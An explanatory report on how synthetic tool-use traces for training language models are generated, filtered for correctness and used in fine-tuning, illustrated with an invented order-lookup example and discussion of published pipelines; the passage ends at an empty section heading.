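# How generated tool-use traces are made, filtered for correctness and used as training data

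## What a tool-use trace is and how a model is trained on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model alone cannot look anything up or change anything outside its text. Tool use is the usual way around this limit. The model writes a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format, such as a search query, a calculation or a shell command. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result, called an *observation*, to the text for the model to read. The *environment* is the software in which the calls run, including any files or databases they can change.

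Models learn to use tools largely by imitation. Developers collect records of a model working through tasks with tools, keep those that pass some check, and train a model to reproduce them. Each record is called a *trace* (many papers say "trajectory") and contains the written reasoning, tool calls, observations and final answer from one attempt.

### One trace in full

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, write a trace as a sequence of states and actions:

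$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_K, a_K)$$

The state $s_1$ is the original prompt. An action $a_i$ is everything the model writes in one turn, which is some reasoning followed by either a tool call or the final answer. Each later state $s_i$ is the whole record up to that point, so it contains $s_{i-1}$, $a_{i-1}$ and the environment's reply to $a_{i-1}$. The last action, $a_K$, contains the final answer. A "step" below means one action.

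Goldie and colleagues produced such sequences by prompting Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to put any search query or arithmetic expression between a pair of tags. A program finds the tags, runs the query or expression, adds the result to the prompt and has the model continue. This repeats for up to five steps for factual questions and ten for school mathematics.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A user asks a shop's model whether order 118 cost more than £500. The order has two items, at £310 and £250, so the right answer is yes. The model has one tool, which returns the items and prices of an order. The table below shows trace A. Its last column relates to the training loss, which is explained later.

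| Part | Text | Written by | Loss mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question ($s_1$) | Did order 118 cost more than £500? | user | 0 |
| Reasoning ($a_1$) | I need the prices of the items in order 118. | model | 1 |
| Tool call ($a_1$) | look_up_order(118) | model | 1 |
| Observation (new in $s_2$) | Item 1: £310. Item 2: £250. | environment | 0 |
| Reasoning ($a_2$) | 310 + 250 = 560, which is more than 500. | model | 1 |
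| Answer ($a_2$) | Yes. | model | 1 |

The model makes two more attempts at the same question. In trace B, it looks up order 181 by mistake, gets items that come to £640, and says yes. In trace C, it looks up order 118 and gets the right prices, but adds them up incorrectly to get £460 and says no. Trace B is a *false positive* because its final answer is right although a step it relies on is wrong.

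### The masked loss

*Supervised fine-tuning* takes a model that can already handle language and trains it further to predict the text of given examples. The trace becomes one long string of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. At each position the model has everything before that position to go on, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

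where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The factor $m_t$ is the *loss mask*. It is 1 on tokens the model wrote and 0 on user text and observations. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, has this same loss averaged over a batch of traces, with 1 on reasoning, calls and answers and 0 on the question and the tools' replies.

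A loss of this form rewards the model for copying the trace, whether or not the trace is correct. Suppose that, on reaching the tool call, the model gives 118 a probability of 0.95 and 181 a probability of 0.01 (treating each number as a single token). Trace A, where the target is 118, adds $-\log 0.95$, about 0.05, to the loss at that position. Trace B, where the target is mistakenly 181, adds $-\log 0.01$, about 4.6. The mistake therefore affects the model's training much more than the correct call does, because the model gave it a much lower probability.

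The model can still read tokens with a mask of 0. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains models on physics problems, distinguishes the loss mask from the attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can read. In trace A, the model reads £310 and £250 and learns to write 560 after them, but it is not trained to write the prices. No tool runs at this stage. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), for example, reuses the replies recorded when the traces were made, which also avoids the variation of live tools.

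Observations are usually masked because the environment writes them, so the model will never need to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a model trained on tool output learns to hallucinate it. In the example, a model trained enough times to continue its own call with a list of prices might do the same in use, with made-up prices. *FaithEyes* (2026), on models that process images by writing code, also masks observations so that the model learns to produce code and answers instead of predicting feedback.

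*ACC* (2026) criticizes the convention as a "supervision blind spot", since a token in a tool's reply affects training only through the later tokens that the model wrote. It concludes that the model never learns to integrate evidence scattered over several turns. "Never" seems too strong, because the final answer counts toward the loss and, in trace A, depends on both prices.

A direct test of the convention involves a further stage of training called *reinforcement learning*. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward. Each update then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

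Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 traces of work at a computer terminal, in which observations make up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with the usual mask, which leaves observations out of the loss, and another without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the smaller model then succeeded at 4.5% of single attempts with the mask and 4.4% without it, and the larger model at 9.2% and 7.9%. After identical reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better without the mask (7.2% against 5.6%). The larger model still did better on single attempts with the mask (12.3% against 11.0%), but it was more likely to solve a task at least once in sixteen tries without it (27.0% against 23.6%).

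The differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues' error estimates cover random variation between individual attempts but not between training runs. Still, they also found that fine-tuning with the usual mask made the models worse at predicting terminal output, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that masking is harmless. The convention looks fine for fine-tuning alone, but when reinforcement learning follows, it is more open to doubt than its near-universal use suggests.

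### Who writes the traces

The model that writes the traces is the *teacher*, and the model trained on them is the *student*. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, distillation, in which a weaker student learns to mimic a strong teacher by training on its outputs. One model can also be both teacher and student, as in the early method STaR, which fine-tuned a model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. A teacher's traces suit fine-tuning because fine-tuning learns from fixed examples. *What Broke & Why* warns against reusing them in the common "on-policy" forms of reinforcement learning, whose formulas assume that the model in training made the attempts itself.

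Developers could instead record people at work, but such data are scarce. *SENTINEL* (2026) cites the cost of large-scale human annotation as the reason synthetic data have become a common choice for tool use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an automated pipeline built "to supplement scarce real agentic data". According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models all describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents, but the developers release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made them.

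It is less clear how much money generating traces saves than the usual comparisons suggest. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated traces of desktop computer use at an average of $0.60 each and compared this with $4 to $425 per task for three datasets made by people. They estimated the human figures themselves. For the most expensive dataset, TheAgentCompany, they divided 3,000 reported hours of work by 175 tasks and priced each hour at $2 to $25. Those hours went into creating benchmark tasks, which takes much more work than carrying out a task once while software records it.

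*OpenCUA* (2025) used something closer to plain demonstration. Part-time annotators recorded about 22,000 computer tasks for roughly $20,000, or about 90 cents a task, which is hardly more than the generated traces cost. But the work took six months, and a model still had to write the reasoning, at a further $0.60 per task on average. Speed and the inclusion of written reasoning, which a recording of clicks lacks, may be better arguments for generated traces than cost.

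### Choosing what to keep

Teachers fail often enough that few developers train on every trace. *Rejection sampling* means drawing several traces per task and keeping only those that pass a check. *SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to follow packaged instructions called skills, draws the traces one at a time. If a teacher's attempt fails the checks, the teacher restarts the task without being told what went wrong, until an attempt passes or the budget runs out. Out of 32,000 combinations of a task, a teacher and the software that runs the teacher, 27,164 produced a passing trace.

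A *final-answer filter*, also called outcome filtering in papers, keeps a trace if its end result is right. This means $a_K$ must match the known correct answer $y^*$. For programming tasks, the end result is a code change, which must pass a set of tests.

A *step filter*, or process filtering, keeps a trace only if every step is sound. A judge $J$, usually another language model, assesses each action $a_i$ given the state $s_i$, which includes everything before that action. The trace is kept if $J(s_i, a_i) = 1$ for every $i$. Goldie and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro decide whether each action was reasonable given its state, without showing it any correct answers. A step filter of this kind can keep traces that a final-answer filter would reject. For example, if a search engine returns an outdated page and the model reads it correctly, every step may be reasonable even though the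 answer is wrong.

Both filters take or leave whole traces. The loss mask allows a finer choice, because a developer can set it to 0 on a bad step as easily as on an observation. Slinko and colleagues attach a weight $w_i$ to each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \sum_{t \in a_i} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of action $a_i$. A step that the judge model labels harmful gets $w_i = 0$, and any other step gets 1. The harmful step stays in the context, so the student can learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. *FaithEyes* uses a similar technique for some of its traces, which contain a deliberately wrong first call followed by a correct one. The loss on these traces covers only the last response, because the model might otherwise learn to make a wrong call first on purpose.

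Applied to order 118, with a judge that makes no errors of its own, the methods come out like this:

| Trace | Order looked up | Total | Answer | Final-answer filter | Step filter | Masking single steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 118 | £560 | yes | keeps | keeps | teaches both steps |
| B | 181 | £640 | yes | keeps | drops | teaches neither step |
| C | 118 | £460 | no | drops | drops | teaches the lookup only |

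Trace B's lookup is plainly wrong, but the arithmetic in its second step is correct. A judge that checked only the arithmetic would pass that step. To see that the conclusion does not follow, the judge has to check which order the prices belong to. If the user had asked for the total instead of a yes or no, the final-answer filter would have dropped B along with C, because B's total of £640 does not match the correct total of £560.

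The last column also assumes that the judge reviews every trace. In their main experiment, Slinko and colleagues used it only on traces that had failed the tests and gave every step of a passing trace a weight of 1. Under that scheme, the student trains on the sound lookup from C and on all of B, including the wrong order number.

One stray 181 among thousands of correct lookups may do no harm, because a model that fits its data well reproduces the frequencies in them, and each random slip is rare. But if B came from a habit of the teacher's, such as never comparing the order number in the call with the one in the question, the same fault would recur across the kept traces and the student would probably learn it. A final-answer filter can also discard most of the traces the teacher produced. Slinko and colleagues put the discarded share at about 61% in SWE-smith, a large set of programming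 traces, and some of those runs must contain steps as good as the lookup in C.

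## How traces are generated, according to published recipes

The flaws a filter has to catch depend on how the traces were generated. The model wrote trace A in the order it appears on the page. Many published recipes produce traces that look just like it but were written in a different order. Some start from the right answer and have a model write reasoning that leads to it. Others run the tool calls first and write the question afterwards. A model that writes toward a known ending will usually reach it, even if the steps don't support it.

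### Models that learn from their own solutions

The basic loop comes from work on reasoning without tools. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions with known answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers kept the solutions with right answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, had the improved model try all the questions again, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

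A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to this loop. In a step they call rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer to such questions in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. They left the hint out of the training example, so the model appears to have found the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the final training set covered 78.2% of the questions with unaided solutions and another 8.5% with hinted ones. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without hints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hints added only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

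Right answers with poor reasoning appeared immediately. A guess among five options is right one time in five, and some of the model's correct solutions just assert that the answer must have a certain property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore correct. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those from the plain loop. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense. They left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning when guessing is easy, and gave as their example yes-or-no decisions, a category that includes the question about order 118.

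Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a simpler variant with one round and no hints, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's own solutions, then used those models to generate 100 new solutions per problem. They threw out any solution with a wrong answer or an equation that did not hold when Python evaluated it. When several solutions used the same list of equations, they kept only one.

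Most of the correct solutions were duplicates. The 7-billion-parameter model generated an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 were distinct. Training on those distinct solutions raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model generated 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 were distinct, and training on them did not improve its accuracy. Training on the pooled solutions of several models raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solutions matters much more than the total number, which fits their finding that keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy.

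They sampled at a temperature (level of randomness) of 0.7, which had consistently worsened the performance of the models in *STaR*. Their models started out far better at the task, and their filter also removed bad arithmetic; either could explain the difference. The equation check is a limited step filter, and trace B would pass it because its sum is correct.

### A teacher searching among real services

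In 2023, Toolformer extended self-generation to tool calls, but most of the recipes below rely on a stronger teacher model. For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) started with a marketplace of web services, each offering one or more APIs (functions that other software can call over the internet). They removed the broken or unreliable APIs, which left 16,464. They then showed ChatGPT a few related APIs at a time and had it invent requests that would need them, producing nearly 200,000 requests.

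ChatGPT also had to fulfil the requests, and a single attempt often failed because one bad call led to another. Qin and colleagues therefore had it search a tree of possible steps. At each step, the model writes a thought, names an API and fills in the parameters, and software makes the real call. The model can then continue from the reply or call a special function to give up on that branch. If it gives up, it returns to an earlier point, where the prompt includes what it has already tried and an instruction to try something different. The search follows one branch to its end before trying another, since one successful path is enough. It produced 126,486 paths, covering about 64% of the requests.

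When searching for a path this way, the teacher can back out of dead ends and use a list of its failed attempts, but the student will have neither advantage. A student that imitates only the successful path is trained on the good choices but not on the search that found them.

*TOUCAN* (2025) shows that using real services scales, with 1.5 million records from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. But real services also limit which tasks the traces can cover, because public services that change something, such as a booking or a payment, usually require an account or registration. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) sorted the tools in existing datasets by function and found that over 75% of them, and in some cases over 90%, only read data. The skew was just as strong in datasets whose tools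 a language model had invented, because models mostly invent read-only tools unless instructed otherwise.

### Simulated users and simulated tools

In customer service, customers reveal what they want bit by bit. Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated the customer with a language model in *APIGen-MT*, which extends APIGen, an earlier pipeline for single exchanges. They argue that writing a whole conversation in one go tends to fail because a single mistake in the middle ruins everything after it, so they split the work into two phases.

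Prabhakar and colleagues generate traces in two phases. In the first, a model writes a blueprint containing the user's request, the calls that would fulfil it, and the information the user should get at the end. The blueprints are based on τ-bench, a benchmark with working copies of an airline's and a retailer's systems. Software runs the calls and checks them against the company's rules, and several judge models vote on whether the task makes sense. A rejected blueprint goes back with a summary of its faults. In the second phase, one model plays the user and another, such as GPT-4o, plays the assistant. The user model is given the request but no information about the tools. The assistant's calls run on the working systems, and the researchers keep the conversation only if the final state of the database and the information given to the user match the blueprint. They released 5,000 such traces.

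The core calls in a blueprint are the ones that change something. The assistant can look up information in any way. If the user wanted a refund on order 118 but the assistant refunded order 181, the database would end up in the wrong state and the trace would fail. The original question changes nothing, so only the reported "yes" can be checked, and trace B would pass again.

Other recipes simulate the tools as well. The report on Kimi K2 (2025), a large open model from Moonshot AI, does not describe its procedure in detail, but *K2-Horizon*, which covers a separate family of models, does. Live MCP servers limit how often a program can call them and fail under heavy use, so a language model replaces them. It reads the tool's documentation and the record of the simulation so far, checks that the call has the right arguments, and writes a realistic reply. Another model simulates the user through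 role inversion: it is given the assistant's role and receives the real assistant's messages as if a user had sent them. It does not receive the assistant's reasoning or tool calls.

According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), training on simulated conversations alone, without reinforcement learning dedicated to tool use, brought a model to 60 points on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

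### Tasks that come with tests

Tasks at a computer terminal can use ordinary software instead of simulated tools, but they are scarce, and each needs its own files and some way to tell whether the model succeeded. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA pipeline, Terminal-Task-Gen, that produces such tasks in two ways.

One way to create a task is to start from an existing problem, for instance in scientific computing. A language model turns it into a terminal task that specifies which packages to install, which file to read the input from and which file to write the result to. The model also writes the input files and tests that check that the output exists, has the right format and contains the right numbers. If the original problem came with a solution, the model can use it to write the tests, but the teacher model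 that attempts the task never receives it. The other way is to start from a list of basic skills in nine areas, such as debugging, security and data processing. The model combines three to five skills into a new scenario and again writes the tests.

Every task runs in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system with its own files. Earlier pipelines built a new container for each task. Pi and colleagues used one ready-made container per task area, so generation needs far fewer resources. They also adapted 163,000 existing prompts from mathematics, 35,000 from programming and 32,000 from software repair. These prompts have no tests, so their traces can't be filtered by whether the final answer is correct. After fine-tuning on the combined data, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%.

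The generated tasks do not include reference solutions, because Pi and colleagues considered it too difficult to produce reliable ones without human checking. If no attempt passes a task's tests, there is therefore no way to tell from the task itself whether it is hard or its tests are wrong.

### Calls first, question afterwards

A recipe that begins with a request wastes effort on requests that no available tool can fulfil. *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) builds the tool calls before writing the request. Its program draws 50 APIs at random. A model picks up to three that could extend the chain of calls built so far, other instances of the model try them, and another model call selects the most useful one and adds it to the chain. A model then writes a user request and a reply to match the chain. The chain and its matching request are complete after ten rounds.

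Zhou and colleagues compared this with the tree search from *ToolLLM*. Their chains contained more calls (3.4 on average against 2.1) and took fewer tool-use steps to produce (20.0 against 34.3), although the number of calls to a language model hardly changed. They also report a pass rate of 99.8%, against 63.8% for the search, but the two rates measure different things. The tree search fails if it cannot fulfil a given request. The reversed method has no request to fulfil, and it failed once in 500 attempts, when none of the calls it tried over ten rounds succeeded. Its high pass rate shows that the calls ran, but is little evidence that a person would ask that question or that those calls are the sensible way to answer it. The dataset is also small, and models trained on it learn to write all their calls at once, without seeing any replies.

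*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that plans each chain of tool calls before running it. A language model writes an abstract template, such as "find the company, retrieve its accounts, analyse them". A search program then chooses a specific tool for each step, using only tools whose required inputs come from earlier steps. Running the calls with real values produced 2,587 valid traces and 616 invalid ones from 676 templates. For each valid trace, a model wrote three requests, from one that spells out the operations to one that states only a broad goal, giving 7,761 tasks in total. The model also wrote the reasoning and the reference answer.

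The vaguer a request is, the more chains may solve it well, but the dataset presents the one that came first as the solution. The checking is also not very independent, because the same model wrote each template, validated the traces from it and wrote the questions.

### Traces extracted from ordinary text

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, GEM, that uses no real tools. It starts from ordinary web pages, which often explain how to do something in several steps, such as claiming back a hospital bill. In a sample of about 250,000 passages, roughly 14% contained such a procedure. A model extracts the steps from a passage and invents a set of tools that could carry them out. GLM-4.6, a strong open model, writes the complete trace in one pass, including the user's messages, the calls and the tools' replies. A further pass makes the trace more complicated.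 Finally, software checks that every call matches the definition of its tool, and a judge model rejects traces containing a parameter value that nothing earlier in the trace supplies.

None of the tool calls in these traces were executed. Training Qwen3-32B on 10,000 of the traces still raised its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used benchmark for tool calls, from 28.4% to 44.9%. Training the same model on a sample of 50,000 traces from *TOUCAN*, which uses real servers, raised its score to 35.0%.

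Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* that traces for complicated tasks must come from working tools, because a language model has trouble keeping complex replies and changes of state consistent. They cite results on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine imitation phone apps. A model with 9 billion parameters completes 26.4% of its harder tasks without further training. Training on ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, two older datasets with simulated replies, reduced this to 12.4% and 15.7%. But training on SimSAT, a newer dataset that also uses simulation, raised it to 65.4%, much closer to the 77.0% that Szot and colleagues reached with working tools. Simulation alone therefore can't explain why the older data did harm. These datasets also differ in their tasks and teachers, so it is hard to say how much working tools add.

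### Reasoning written after the fact

The recipes so far differ in what was already decided when a model wrote the reasoning. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another recipe, which trains models to answer questions about maps and cluttered images with 18 tools, including ones for reading text and drawing a path. GPT-5 writes the traces one step at a time, with several versions of each step. The researchers keep a version if it reaches the right answer. If the answer is wrong, GPT-5 gets error feedback and continues until it reaches the right answer or runs out of turns.

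Another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then rewrites the reasoning in the successful traces to give the student a greater variety of reasoning styles. The calls, replies and answers stay the same.

| Recipe | Writer of the reasoning | Already settled at that point | Calls really ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues | ChatGPT | the request and the replies so far | yes |
| Zelikman and colleagues, hinted part | the student itself | the right answer | no tools |
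| Xu and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | the procedure and the set of tools | no |
| Ouajdi and colleagues | the model that wrote the template | every call and reply | yes |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | every call and reply, and the answer | yes |

It is tempting to read the thought before a call as the reason for the call. Split each action $a_i$ into its reasoning $g_i$ and its call $c_i$. A teacher $T$ that works forward produces them in this order:

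$$g_i \sim p_T(\cdot \mid s_i), \qquad c_i \sim p_T(\cdot \mid s_i, g_i)$$

The call comes from a distribution that depends on the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence it. (Whether it does is another matter. The model might have made the same call after any thought at all.) A rewriter $R$ works from a call that already exists:

$$g'_i \sim p_R(\cdot \mid s_i, c_i, \dots)$$

Here $g'_i$ cannot have influenced $c_i$, so it may be anything from a good explanation of the call to an invented one. The same is true of the reasoning in OpenCUA, which a model added later to recordings of people using their computers.

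The student learns to write in the normal order again, with $g'_i$ after $s_i$ and $c_i$ after both. Its reasoning may therefore come to influence its calls, even though the reasoning in its training data had no influence on the calls there. But the masked loss only rewards predicting the right tokens. If the call can be predicted from the question alone, the student can learn to make the call directly and write reasoning that doesn't affect it. Researchers can't tell from the training data which of these happened. They would have to change the student's reasoning and see whether the call changes with it.

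Rewriting can also hide errors. Suppose a rewriter receives trace B and cannot change its lookup of order 181. It has to give a reason for a call that has no good one, and a fluent model might write that order 118 appears in the system under 181. The slip has become a false claim with an argument behind it, which a judge model may be more likely to accept and a student more likely to learn as a rule. Error feedback makes traces with hidden errors more common. A teacher that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question and learns that this is wrong can switch to "yes", so trace C could pass on its second try with its faulty sum uncorrected.

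It is unclear how much harm this does in practice, but Ouajdi and colleagues have one relevant result. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of their examples, computing the loss either on everything the model writes or with the reasoning masked out. On 200 test tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model gave a final answer in 53.5% of cases before this training, 86.0% after training with the reasoning masked, and 17.5% after training on the reasoning too. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern (41.0%, 59.5% and 35.0%, in the same order).

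These figures count all answers given, right or wrong. The better 9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 8% of the numbers in the reference answers. The experiment also does not show that the reasoning did harm because it was written after the calls. These models already had their own way of reasoning, and training them on another model's short explanations may have damaged it, whenever those explanations were written. Comparing these results with training on reasoning that a teacher wrote before its calls, on the same tasks, would distinguish the two possible causes.

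### Which kinds of variety pay off

Most recipes aim for variety, but few measure which kinds are useful. Szot and colleagues, at Apple, measured this on a large scale. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 imitation apps, for shopping, fitness, messaging and so on, with 10,472 functions between them. About 60% of the functions change data, so lookups don't dominate as they usually do. For each task, the model also wrote an instruction, a starting database, a program that solves the task, and a verifier, which is a program that inspects the final database and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They kept a task only if the verifier returned 0 at the start and 1 after the solution had run. This check removes impossible tasks and verifiers that always return 1, but not verifiers that are too lenient, such as one that accepts a refund on any order.

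GLM-5.2 attempted each task up to four times, and they kept the first attempt that passed. The result was 458,752 tasks with one trace each. They fine-tuned 849 models on different selections from this pool, with four sizes of student from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The selections varied in four ways:

- $A$, the number of apps
- $T$, the number of instructions per app
- $S$, the number of different starting databases for each instruction
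- $D$, the amount of irrelevant data in each database, from 1 (only what the task needs) to 4

The number of tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$, so with a fixed $N$, more apps mean fewer instructions for each. The best split depends on $N$. For the 9-billion-parameter student, 8 apps were best with 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly better with 4,096 or more. One database per instruction was enough up to about 512 tasks, two were best up to about 4,096, and four beyond that. Irrelevant data also helped mainly in large training sets. Small sets of apps did worse at large $N$, but not simply because there were no functions left to use, since even with 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks typically used only about half of an app's functions.

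Szot and colleagues summarize this in a formula for a student's score, scaled to run from 0 (no gain from training) to 1 (the best result of any model):

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each student size. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with more apps, more databases and more irrelevant data. The second describes how quickly a student approaches that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. When fitted without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, the formula predicted those runs with an average error of 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that uses only the number of tasks.

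The formula gives little guidance on which kind of variety to increase, because $A$, $S$ and $D$ appear only as a product, so doubling any of them has the same predicted effect. One of the two benchmarks behind the score also consists of tasks from the same generator. The recommended mix seems to help smaller students most. With 32,768 tasks in both cases, it beat a mix with fewer apps and more instructions on AppWorld's harder tasks by 6.6 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter student, 3.2 for the 9-billion one and 0.3 for the 27-billion one.

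Szot and colleagues warn that the formula may not carry over to other pipelines. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the general idea in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, a report on the open project OpenThoughts-Agent. They compared 95 sources of tasks by generating 10,000 traces from each and training the same small model on each set. Success on a set of software repair tasks ranged from 0% to about 32% across sources. A mix of the best four sources gave more balanced results than the best one alone, and in their largest runs they had to add more sources because repeating the top few produced smaller and smaller gains.

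Making individual tasks harder is less certain to help. *DIVE* (2026) builds its tasks in rounds. Between one round and three, the number of calls per task rose from 4.6 to 10.1, and the share of tasks that a test model could solve fell from 66.8% to 41.2%. *DIVE* attributes the fall to harder tasks, but a growing share of broken tasks would also lower the solve rate. When Raoof and colleagues had language models make their task descriptions harder or add constraints, none of the variants reliably beat the originals.

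### What the recipes leave out

A new dataset usually outperforms others in the paper that introduces it, but the same data can give quite different results elsewhere. Prabhakar and colleagues report that their models beat GPT-4o on BFCL. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the released *APIGen-MT* data, its score on the multi-turn part of that benchmark rose by about one point. Both results can be true because the base models, the amount of data and the training settings differ, but readers can't tell from either result how much the recipe contributes. Szot and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own comparison with earlier datasets, some of which were smaller and came with reinforcement learning.

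Published recipes also seldom include failures. *STaR*'s account of random sampling and Ouajdi and colleagues' result on masked reasoning are useful largely because they are exceptions. Most importantly, readers can infer almost nothing from a recipe's benchmark success about how many of its kept traces are false positives, because a dataset can contain many of them and still improve a model that initially scored 3%.

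The leading developers disclose even less. Raoof and colleagues cite DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model whose report runs to more than 50 pages but describes the training data in two paragraphs. Most of the detailed recipes come from academic groups and companies' research teams, who fine-tune fairly small models. It is not publicly known whether, or in what proportion, the strongest models learned from traces with hinted answers or rewritten thoughts.

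## The checks that decide which traces are kept

Developers usually start with the checks that need the least computation, so that the more demanding ones have fewer traces to process. A program can check the format of a trace almost instantly, while the most demanding check described here has a second model attempt each task eight times. Most checks cover only one part of a trace, such as the form of a call or the final answer, and miss errors anywhere else.

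### Format, execution and meaning

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, set a pattern that many later pipelines follow. They collected 3,673 working functions, most of them from the marketplace of web services behind *ToolLLM*. Language models then wrote pairs, each consisting of a user's request and the tool calls that would fulfil it. Every pair went through three stages:

1. A program checks the format. The output must be valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and every function and argument in it must exist.
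2. Software runs the calls and discards the pair if one of them ends in an error, such as a timeout or an argument of the wrong type.
3. A judge model reads the request, the calls and the results, and decides whether they fit together.

They tried this with four generators and aimed for 40,000 pairs from each:

| Generator | Removed for format | Removed at execution | Removed by the judge | Kept |
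| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 84% |

The judge accounts for between a quarter and a half of the removals. Among pairs whose calls ran without error, it rejected 32% of those from DeepSeek-Coder and 6% of those from DeepSeek-V2. So running without error is weak evidence that a call was the right one, especially if the generator is weak.

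The judge's prompt lists five grounds for rejection, including incorrect arguments, the wrong number of calls and irrelevant results. The judge has to give written reasons only when it rejects a pair, so it can pass one without giving any.

Liu and colleagues also had three people inspect 600 of the pairs that passed. They found "minor issues" in 28, such as inaccurate parameter values or unnecessary calls. The word "minor" seems to understate the problem, since an inaccurate parameter value is the error in trace B, which looks up order 181 instead of 118. At the same rate, about 2,800 of the roughly 60,000 released pairs would have such issues. The pipeline also uses accepted pairs as examples for generating more, so a mistake that passes the checks can lead to similar mistakes in new pairs.

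The COVERT pipeline, described in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses the same three kinds of check but replaces the execution stage with stricter rules. A program checks that each call includes the parameters required by the tool's definition, and that the values have the right type and are on the list or in the range the tool allows. For example, an order number of "abc" would fail, but 181 would pass.

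Checking execution misses the same mistakes. The shop's software returns the contents of order 181 without an error because the order exists. Execution checks can also remove good traces, for instance when a web service is down. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which generates traces for questions about images, rejects every trace that contains a failed tool execution, so its student gets no examples of recovering from one. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a limited number of attempts to repair a failed call, and a program checks that the repaired version still targets the same resource with the same type of operation. A failed call disqualifies the trace only if it remains unresolved.

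When tools are simulated, running without error is even weaker evidence that a trace is correct, because a language model can write a plausible reply to almost any call. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), the source of the SimSAT data, therefore reports a separate audit of the simulator. A judge model checked 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 successful traces against the tool's definition, the call and any changes made earlier in the trace. Most replies do not depend on earlier events, so the average pass rate overstates how well the simulator handles the harder cases, where a reply has to reflect an earlier change. One such case is a lookup of an order that the assistant has just cancelled.

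### Where an argument's value came from

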